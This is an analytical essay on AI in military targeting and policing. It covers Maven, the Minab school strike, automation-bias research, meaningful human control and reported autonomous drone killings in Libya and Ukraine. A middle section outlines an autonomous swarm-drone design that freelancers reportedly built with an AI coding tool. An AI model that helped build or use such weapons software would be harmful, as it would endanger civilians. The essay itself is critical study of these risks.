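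Maven's image recognition was unimpressive at first. According to figures published in 2024 and repeated by Military Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. It has probably improved a lot since. Even at that earlier accuracy, it could be useful to an army with more video than its analysts could watch, provided that someone checked what it found.

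A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish whether the people inside were fighters, and the commander had very little time to find out.

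Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the US military began using Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased, but this is weak evidence against the software because the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there that year. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare them with other strikes. According to Airwars, which records civilian casualties, an official first said publicly in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify targets for particular strikes, which hit more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria in one night.

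### What went wrong in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

Keaten's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts working for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd the same day. The experts said the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab, though the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to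 The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

AI played a large part in the wider campaign. The military confirmed that it was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). US forces had hit about 5,500 targets by 11 March (The Washington Post, 2026). The United States has not said which of these Maven proposed, so no one can calculate how many civilians died in strikes that AI recommended.

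The mistake in Minab started with old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and American databases still listed it as part of the base. Satellite pictures had shown separate walls and a playground for years, and the school had a website. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that at least some analysts noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that one of them had raised concerns as early as 2019. The school still remained on lists of verified targets.

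People then made choices that left the old record in place. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm prevention staff by about 90%, that Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official had reviewed the site.

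The evidence of a software error is much weaker than Erfan's title suggests. No one has published a finding that an algorithm mistook a picture of the school for one of a barracks. Early reports blamed Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that the military used within Maven, and The Decoder reported that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the school.

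Maven may still have contributed. Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, it passed on what the database contained. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

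CNN's sources described warnings that people ignored, while Bloomberg's described an expected warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the target-development platform issued general reminders about old files but Maven did not flag the particular problem with this one. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is what happened without the Pentagon's report.

AI also made the pace of the campaign possible. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and the military had prepared many of the targets long before, so the average doesn't measure how much attention each target got. But with Maven's help, staff reportedly built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Albergotti's sources blame humans for the strike, and the evidence mostly supports them. Humans also decided to use the time the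 software saved to hit more targets instead of checking them.

The military has since used AI to improve the checks. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command and Palantir changed Maven to reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Maven still cannot correct the main databases by itself. A tool like this might well have saved the school, since even an internet search would have revealed it. Objections to AI in targeting that rest on Minab therefore depend on how AI is designed and used, and some are better objections to using it for speed than to using it at all.

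### Automation bias

Automation bias, which means trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data may have made the second mistake.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely on a computer's advice. Students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, most students followed the recommendation, although they had learned in training that the instruments were reliable.

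*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people decided whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. They briefly saw a series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian, then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

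The experiment showed participants each picture for less than a second to make them unsure. Unsure people have good reason to listen to an adviser, and the participants did not know that this one was useless. The result is therefore more worrying for an officer who only glimpses the evidence than for one who can study it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could leave them more trusting of it than no introduction would.

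*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) studied how the design of a review affects its quality. In the study, 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. A targeting system could easily create the same incentive if an officer can approve a strike with one click but has to write a justification for refusing.

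All four studies tested students or members of the public. Officers have more training and more to lose from a mistake, but they are also more likely to be tired, frightened or under orders to hurry. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about how far they trust AI. They are closer to the people who approve targets, but a survey of trust cannot show whether an officer would notice a wrong target. The best evidence would come from experiments in which serving targeting officers review realistic files containing known mistakes. Armed forces may have run such experiments, but they have not published enough to show how often their officers miss the mistakes.

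### When approval is a real check

An officer needs time to read the evidence before weighing it, but no set amount of time guarantees a real check. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a radar is still transmitting, while even a week may be too short to learn whether a man who lives among civilians has left an armed group.

Extra time helps most if the officer has information that did not come from the software. Albergotti reported that the reviewers who looked at the Minab target before the strike had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. They could have read the file carefully and still approved the target, because the file was wrong. The school's website would have been independent evidence. A second program that drew on the same database would have repeated the mistake and made it look better supported, as the witnesses did in the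 Florida case.

The officer also needs the authority to refuse a target without damaging their career. A formal right to reject targets has little effect if superiors demand a certain number of strikes each day. The Lavender sources described the army's "sweeping approval" for the lists, which was a decision someone senior had already made. A junior officer who spent an hour on each name would have been resisting that policy, regardless of any formal rules about human judgment.

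More accurate software can still lead to more mistaken strikes if it recommends more targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. An officer with good independent evidence catches eight of the ten, which leaves two mistaken strikes. The software then improves until only 5% of its proposals are wrong, but it now proposes 1,000 targets, so 50 are wrong. If the officer still catches 80% of them, ten mistaken strikes go ahead, five times as many as before. In practice the officer would probably catch a smaller share, with a tenth of the time to check each target.

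Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that more strikes may end a war sooner, and that commanders without software also approve bad targets. But the first reply is a case for attacking more targets, and an army that relies on it should not also claim that the software spares civilians unless total civilian deaths fall.

Armed forces could measure how well officers catch wrong targets before approving them. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and counting how many the screeners miss. An army could add false targets to its lists, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them, and count how many its officers approve. It could also record how often officers refuse real recommendations. A refusal rate close to zero might mean that the officers are careless or that the software is excellent. But if the software was known to be wrong 10%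 of the time, a rate that low would show that officers were approving most of its errors.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires more than a person's approval. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it should hold fire if there is good reason to. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

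They count the people and procedures around a machine as part of the system. In their view, having a person press the button does not guarantee control, because that person may not understand what the button does or may have no way to learn of a reason not to press it.

In case A, the police have a good reason to stop someone if a court currently wants him. The software responds only to his face, so it will produce the same alert if the court withdraws its warrant but his picture stays on the watchlist. The system as a whole can still meet the tracking condition if an officer checks the record and acts on it. It failed to meet that condition when officers disregarded Shaun Thompson's documents. An officer can meet the tracing condition if he knows that a match score measures only resemblance, but an investigator who treats a list of search results as proof can't meet it.

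The decision in Case B needs to respond to many more reasons. The man may have left the armed group, he may be trying to surrender, or his children may have just come home. Any of these would change a score based on his phone records and contacts slowly, if at all, so the people around the software have to do nearly all of the responding. In the 20-second review that the Lavender source described, the target's sex was the only fact that could have changed the outcome. In Minab, the most important fact about the building had been true for years, and neither the software nor its users responded to it.

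Lavender less clearly failed the tracing condition. An officer who never learned why the software had chosen a name could hardly have understood the decision. But if a senior commander knew about the 10% error rate and told officers to adopt the lists anyway, the strikes trace back to someone who may have understood the system quite well. That commander could then be held responsible, but meeting the condition would not have protected anyone. This is a reason to insist on both conditions, since an army could meet the tracing condition by appointing a well-informed commander who is willing to accept many wrongful deaths.

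In principle, both conditions can be met in either case A or case B. An army officer who has a day to study one house, with fresh video and real freedom to call off the strike, may have more control than a constable who trusts every alert. But an army would have to work harder than the police to meet both conditions, and might have to propose far fewer targets.

### One chain from camera to missile

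Some critics argue that surveillance and killing are parts of one process, so any line between them is false. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and when. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that commercial AI models trained on personal data can contribute to military surveillance and targeting, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this.

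Police and militaries share tools as well as data. According to Albergotti, Palantir built Maven on top of Gotham, a platform that police forces also use. Clearview had sold its face-matching system to the police before it approached Ukraine. A phone company that keeps location records for billing may be storing the data that a system like Where's Daddy? needs. On this view, people who accept a camera on a shopping street because it cannot hurt anyone are ignoring what a government could later do with the data it produces.

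The objection is right about where targets come from, and it gives people who build surveillance systems a good reason to care who else might use them. But two uses can share their early steps and still differ morally. An ambulance crew and an artillery crew may use the same map, but driving to a patient is not part of shelling a town. To show that the line is false, the critics must establish that nothing important happens between the surveillance and the strike.

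Those who defend the line can reply that it falls at the moment of approval. Until then, the software has produced information that a person can doubt or ignore, and approval turns that information into an attack. This would explain why an analyst who maps a neighbourhood has not decided to kill anybody in it, and why a weapon that attacks without approval seems to cross a line that Maven does not, even if both use the same image recognition.

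The reply works when the approver really decides, but not when the approver only confirms the software's choice. If the Lavender sources are right, an officer's review changed few results and hardly improved a wrongly marked man's chance of survival. The reply also works poorly when earlier steps have settled the matter. The people who approved the Minab strike may have been free to refuse, but the record in front of them described a military base, so the decision they made was not about whether to bomb a school.

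Even a perfect approval step would not distinguish case B from case A, because a police officer approves the stop in case A too. Only the officer in case B approves a death, but classifying the cases by that difference would put a careful officer using Maven in the same category as a careful officer using a paper map, since both approve deaths.

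## Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action

In case C, an officer sends a drone into an area and the drone finds something to attack. Nobody approves the strike, so it lacks the check in case B, which an officer can carry out well or badly. People still make most of the decisions: whether to attack, where and for how long the drone may search, and what kind of target it may hit. The drone selects which truck or person to hit, and when.

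### From launch to impact

Engineers build a weapon's target profile long before launch. In an older weapon, the profile may be little more than the signals that certain radars give off, while in a newer one it is often a classifier, software trained on labelled pictures to tell a truck from a tree.

The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes an attempt to build a complete system of this kind. A small group of Russian freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They trained a classifier on captured footage from Ukraine to sort targets, including people, into "friendly" and "enemy". If those were the only two categories, the software could not mark anyone as a civilian. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Other software would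 steer the drone using its camera and send the command to detonate. The project was still in development when Anthropic blocked the group's accounts.

Before a mission, an operator sets the search area and perhaps a time limit. The operator may also load pictures of the terrain, which the drone compares with the ground below to stay on course. Once the drone arrives, its classifier scores the objects in each camera frame. When an object's score passes the threshold, the drone steers towards that object and explodes.

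Suppose an officer launches such a drone at 10:00, it reaches the search area at 10:20 and it hits a truck at 10:30. Someone watching the drone's video over a working radio link may be able to call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Without a link, the last chance to stop it was at 10:00, when the truck might have been in another town. In case B, an officer would have approved the strike after seeing that truck. If a bus full of civilians had pulled up beside it at 10:25, he could have waited. In case C, without a link, the officer would not have known about the bus and could not have called off the attack even if he had.

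Like many ordinary weapons, the drone in case C cannot be recalled. But a soldier who fires a bullet usually knows whom he is shooting at, while the officer in case C knows only what kind of target the drone will search for.

How much of the decision an officer delegates to a drone depends partly on what is in the area he chooses for it. If the only vehicle for miles is one enemy truck, choosing the area almost amounts to choosing the truck. If the area contains fifty people and the drone will attack one of them, the officer has left nearly all the choice to the machine.

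### Five borderline weapons

The definition of an autonomous weapon fits that drone easily, but people disagree about several older or simpler weapons.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the machine does | Does a machine make the lethal decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Explodes under whoever treads on it | Yes, if "decision" includes a simple trigger |
| Cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates | The target | Navigates | No |
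| Ship's automatic missile defence | When to switch it on, and what counts as a threat | Picks incoming objects and fires | It decides to fire, but normally at a missile with nobody on board |
| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | The target | Follows and hits it | No, unless it switches targets |
| Loitering weapon that hunts radars | The area and the type of radar | Picks the radar and the moment | Yes |

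People disagree about whether a landmine selects its targets. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces an article by James Vincent of The Verge, who notes that if a killer robot is any machine that targets combatants without human oversight, a landmine is one. Many people find that absurd, because a mine does not compare its victim with anything. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades. A mine does not select its target if selecting requires some computing, but it does if selecting only means that no person picked the victim. The second meaning better describes what people have handed over.

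A cruise missile can kill the wrong people without selecting its own target. The missiles that hit the school in Minab, for example, apparently went where people had sent them. It may be harder to tell whether newer missiles select their own targets. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computer, of a type common in robots, inside a Russian S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. Such a computer could help a missile navigate or choose a target, and finding it in the wreckage does not show which.

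The US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, like a sentry gun, react faster than any human supervisor, according to *Warfare*. People who think supervision is enough will say that a human remains in charge, while sceptics will say that the supervisor can do little more than switch the system on or off. Both sides usually worry less about these weapons than about armed drones because these weapons target objects rather than people, except in accidents where an air-defence system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a threat.

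Drones that lock on to a target are now common in Ukraine. Russia's Tyuvik attack drone strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Neither the American definition nor the ICRC's counts this as autonomous. But if smoke hides the vehicle and the software then picks up a different one, the machine would have chosen a target that nobody intended. Other drones switch from human to AI control in flight. Ukraine has said that AI took over the search and the strike when drones it had sent against Russian aircraft lost contact, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. With such drones, enemy jamming partly determines whether a person or a machine completes the attack.

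The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences, is the clearest of the five cases. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for a radar to switch on, and then dives on it. Its manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Some people still prefer the term "loitering munition", partly because a military radar is so unlike anything civilians carry. The Harpy may nevertheless kill the radar's crew without anyone having chosen that particular crew as a target.

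### Libya in 2020

The first widely reported attack on people by autonomous weapons, in Libya in 2020, may not have happened. In March of that year, during the country's civil war, forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts wrote a year later that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, it was programmed to attack without needing a data link to its operator.

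The panel did not say that any autonomous weapon had killed someone without supervision, although headlines soon announced that killer robots had arrived. It wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had carried out the hunt. It also described what the autonomous weapons could do without a data link, but not how anyone used them that day. The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" about Haftar's air-defence systems, and attributed those losses to both types of aircraft.

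Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 drone in Libya, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone could strike autonomously. STM's own publicity had described machine-learning software for attacking vehicles and people, which gives reason to doubt the denial. Still, McDonald pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it difficult to attribute any death to one weapon.

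We may never know whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons researcher who thinks the panel's report "heavily implies" that it was, told Vincent that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is in control.

### The test near Bakhmut

The evidence from Ukraine is more direct. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line two years earlier in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts the interview. The drones searched an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no radio link or video feed. Ukraine later sent piloted drones to check the result, which Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

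This is an admission from the side that launched the drones, which nobody has for Libya, but it comes from one man who makes drones for a living. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. Nobody watched the attack, so the conclusion that these drones killed those soldiers depends on what others saw afterwards, at a heavily contested part of the front where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. The account is plausible because the technology existed by then, but it remains unproven.

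According to Small Wars Journal, future attacks will likely present the same difficulty, because a drone with no communications link may leave no video or operator's log. That would make it easier for an army to conceal an unlawful strike.

If the account is true, the drones barely had to distinguish between targets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says they were set to destroy anything in a given area. The human decision was therefore like deciding to shell a field, and its lawfulness depended mostly on whether any civilians were there. The results also seem modest for ten drones. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved.

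### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

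According to a New York Times investigation published in August and summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, to fly to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to find something it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

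One piece of evidence for autonomy is that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. It is therefore very unlikely that a pilot was steering them by radio, but drones flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine, but that doesn't show what they were used for.

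Russia had not encrypted the data on the modules, so Ukrainian experts could examine the stored terrain pictures and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. If they read the code correctly, the drone was built to do more than follow a route. The only public description of the code comes from these experts, who belong to one side in the war.

Some of this account is still inference. The reporters photographed wreckage from two other drones, which had failed to explode. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people, so readers have to trust the investigators that it carried the same equipment. The published accounts also do not establish that it had already selected a tank when it hit the wall.

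Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war. The software in Zaporizhzhia looked for tanks and seems not to have interpreted the law at all. It was up to the people who sent the drone to judge whether attacking a petrol station in a city was lawful.

The three deaths probably had more to do with bad flying than with a bad choice of target. A pilot with a video feed might have steered around the building, although piloted drones hit buildings too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths. But the operators also selected a place. If their target was the petrol station, the software only had to choose which part of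 it to hit, and the drone was much like one that locks on. If their target was any propane tank it could find, the attack was a small version of case C.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing their own in Crimea. According to Meduza, as of August the only machine vision that either side used on a large scale locked onto a target after a person had chosen it.

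### Why armies want autonomy

Jamming is the most pressing reason to automate targeting in Ukraine. Both armies flood radio frequencies with noise, and a piloted drone that loses its signal is likely to miss. By 2024 Ukraine was using software from a local company, NORDA Dynamics, to guide drones through jamming, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* cites data suggesting that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, and the typical gain may be well below that maximum, but even a much smaller gain would matter to an army that is short of skilled pilots.

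Radio links can also get pilots killed. The Russian freelancers' swarm included software to trace a drone's control signal back to its pilot. A pilot who never transmits is much harder to find. Remote control already keeps crews away from the people they attack, so the extra protection they get from autonomy may come mostly from not having to transmit.

A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and if several arrive together, people cannot assess them one at a time. This is why navies have accepted automatic defences for decades with little public protest.

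Autonomy also removes the need for a pilot for every drone. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planned battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step. The computers are cheap, and the war has produced plenty of training material, including about two million hours of drone video that Ukraine collected in 2024 alone.

In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist argues that responsible governments will use autonomous weapons to protect their troops, defend infrastructure and strike military targets more precisely. He wants strict rules against using them on civilians but does not reject the weapons themselves. Small Wars Journal warns that once one side's autonomous swarms prove effective, others will feel pressure to copy them, including states that would rather keep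 people involved.

Speed and jamming justify different kinds of weapon. The need for speed is a good argument for shooting down missiles automatically, which doesn't require a machine to select people as targets. Lock-on, which lets a drone keep following a target the pilot has chosen after the signal fails, solves much of the jamming problem as long as the pilot can see the target first. An army needs a drone that finds its own targets mainly when jamming covers the whole approach and nobody can identify the target before launch, which is also when the officer launching it knows least about who is there.

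### Whether old weapons settle the matter

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks the alarm about a new moral threshold is misplaced. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he points out that many munitions already strike people with no human supervision at the moment of impact. Armies have spent centuries increasing the distance between attacker and target, and at long range nobody can consider each enemy's humanity. He says critics must explain why a drone that picks out only legitimate targets would be less humane than long-range artillery that kills everyone nearby.

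In Nasu's view, a commander must still limit where and how the weapon operates, and could avoid most problems of distinction by using it only where no civilians are present. Even there, some soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender. If a commander knows that the weapon cannot recognise them, launching it may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter, meaning to accept no surrenders.

Critics can reply that the accepted automatic weapons operate under much tighter limits. The ICRC told states in 2021 that armed forces used them mostly away from civilians, for limited periods and under close supervision. It saw growing military interest in using autonomous weapons over larger areas, for longer, in cities and with less supervision. A Phalanx gun protects one ship against things flying towards it, while a drone searching a town has to distinguish its targets from everything else there.

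People are harder to recognize as targets than missiles are, because a person can surrender or can carry a rifle only to guard a farm. Nasu distinguishes the Kargu-2 from the Harpy on the grounds that the Kargu-2's designers meant it to attack people.

An engineer can write down which radar signals will trigger a Harpy, but a machine-learning classifier derives its rule for recognising a soldier from examples, and it may rely on details that its makers never noticed. Kallenborn cites research in which changing a single pixel completely changed what a vision system reported. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that machine-learning weapons adapt in real time, so nobody can fully predict them. This may be true of some, but a classifier that finished its training before launch will not learn in flight. It can still behave in ways its user did not expect if the battlefield looks different from the training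 pictures.

None of these features is entirely new. Landmines have always attacked people, and they are worse than any classifier at telling a soldier from a child. The Harpy already searches large areas. Learned recognition is newer, but the objection to it, that it makes a weapon less predictable, is a matter of degree. Nasu is therefore right that the absence of a human at the moment of killing did not begin with AI. That does not make the absence acceptable, and landmines are an awkward precedent for defending it because most states have banned the anti-personnel kind.

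His comparison with artillery works well for the test near Bakhmut. If a commander could lawfully have shelled that field, ten drones that attacked only the soldiers and vehicles in it probably did no more harm than shells would have. The comparison is weaker in a town. An artillery commander who knows that a street contains both fighters and families has to decide whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, and may have to hold fire. If he had an autonomous drone instead, he might launch it because he expects the software to distinguish the fighters from the families. The attack would then be lawful only if the drone could make that distinction, which commanders have never relied on artillery shells to do.

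## Error: why a wrong match and a wrong strike are weighed differently

Police facial recognition sometimes misidentifies people, and much of the public tolerates that. The software a military drone uses to tell fighters from civilians will sometimes be wrong too. People who treat these errors differently usually reason that nobody can undo a strike on the wrong person, and that there are fewer checks to catch the mistake before it causes harm than in a police stop. They conclude that an error rate acceptable on a shopping street is too high for a weapon.

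How often software misidentifies people depends heavily on the system and the setting. About one in 208 of the Met's live facial recognition alerts was false, while about one in ten of Lavender's selections was reportedly wrong.

Nobody can bring back a person killed by mistake. Some of the harm in police cases is permanent too, since the Tennessee woman will never get back her six months in jail. But dropping the case at least stopped the harm from growing, and she is alive to seek compensation.

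The claim about checks is usually right, because people can still correct a police mistake after an officer has acted on it. But extra checks add little if they all rely on the same outdated record, as they apparently did in Minab.

With those qualifications, the same error rate is harder to tolerate in a weapon than in police facial recognition. The argument does not yet establish how accurate a weapon would have to be, or whether a soldier would make fewer errors.

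### How sure is sure enough

Suppose someone has to decide at once whether to act on an identification that has a probability p of being right. Acting on a correct identification brings a benefit B, acting on a wrong one has a cost C, and doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C. That is more than zero only if

p > C / (B + C)

The table works this out for three invented costs.

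| Cost of acting wrongly | p must be above | Highest tolerable share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit (C = B) | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Nine times the benefit (C = 9B) | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| Ninety-nine times the benefit (C = 99B) | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

A short police stop does little harm to an innocent person, so an officer can reasonably act on a weak match. In the hypothetical crowd described earlier, about one alert in twelve was correct, so stopping everyone the camera flagged would make sense if the benefit of finding one wanted person outweighed the harm of eleven needless stops.

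An air strike is at the other end of the scale. If one in ten of Lavender's names was wrong, the probability p that a listed man was a fighter was 0.9. Bombing him only because he was listed would then make sense only to someone who thought killing an innocent man was less than nine times as bad as killing a fighter was good.

The required certainty depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of acting correctly, so a terrible mistake does not always demand near-certainty. War can raise the benefit as well as the harm, because an attacker who gets through may kill a whole crew. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules of attack, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no figure for how much doubt is enough.

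The formula also needs changing if a strike will kill bystanders, because they die whether or not the target is the right man. If D is the harm of their deaths, the condition becomes p > (C + D) / (B + C). Once D is as large as B, p would have to exceed 1, so no improvement in recognition could justify the strike.

### From error rates to expected harm

The formula applies to a single decision. A rough way to compare whole systems is to multiply how often each identifies the wrong person, the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time, and the amount of harm that follows.

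In the example below, 1% of each system's identifications are wrong. A needless stop counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful death as 10,000. Police officers stop six of every ten people the camera wrongly flags, as they did with the Met's ten false alerts. The officer in case B catches half of the software's mistakes. All the figures except the police stop rate are invented.

| Case | Share of identifications that are wrong | Chance nobody catches the mistake in time | Harm | Expected harm per identification |
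|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: street camera | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.006 |
| B: strike that an officer approves | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 |
| C: drone out of radio contact | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

The expected harm in case B is more than 8,000 times that in case A, but case C is only twice as harmful as case B. Nearly all of the gap between the camera and the drone comes from the difference between a stop and a death, and very little from removing the officer. Case B would be a tenth as harmful as case C if the officer caught nine mistakes in ten, and equally harmful if the officer approved everything. The expected harm from the camera would double if one needless stop in 10,000 ended in a death.

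The difference is very large but still one of degree, because the drone would match the camera if it misidentified only one target in about 1.7 million. Engineering limits make it unlikely that anyone will build such a drone soon. The calculation also treats each mistake separately, although one fault in a program may affect every weapon that runs it.

### What irreversibility adds

The figures for the harm of each error already include much of the finality of death. A mistaken killing counts as more harmful than a mistaken stop largely because nobody can reverse it, while an officer can end a stop. Many people feel that this finality makes the comparison more than a matter of size, but adding irreversibility as a separate objection risks counting the same harm twice.

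It does add the value of waiting, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose an officer is 92% sure of a man's identity, and the harm of a mistaken strike is nine times the benefit, B, of a correct one. The formula requires only 90% certainty, so the officer may strike, and striking now is worth 0.92B − 0.08 × 9B, or 0.2B, on average. But suppose another drone could settle the man's identity in an hour, with a 30% chance that he will have gone by then. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.92B, or about 0.64B, which is more than three times as much as striking now.

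A police officer faces this choice less often, because he can stop someone to find out who they are. A strike ends any chance of using what people learn later. In case C, the officer who launches the weapon gives up much of that chance at launch.

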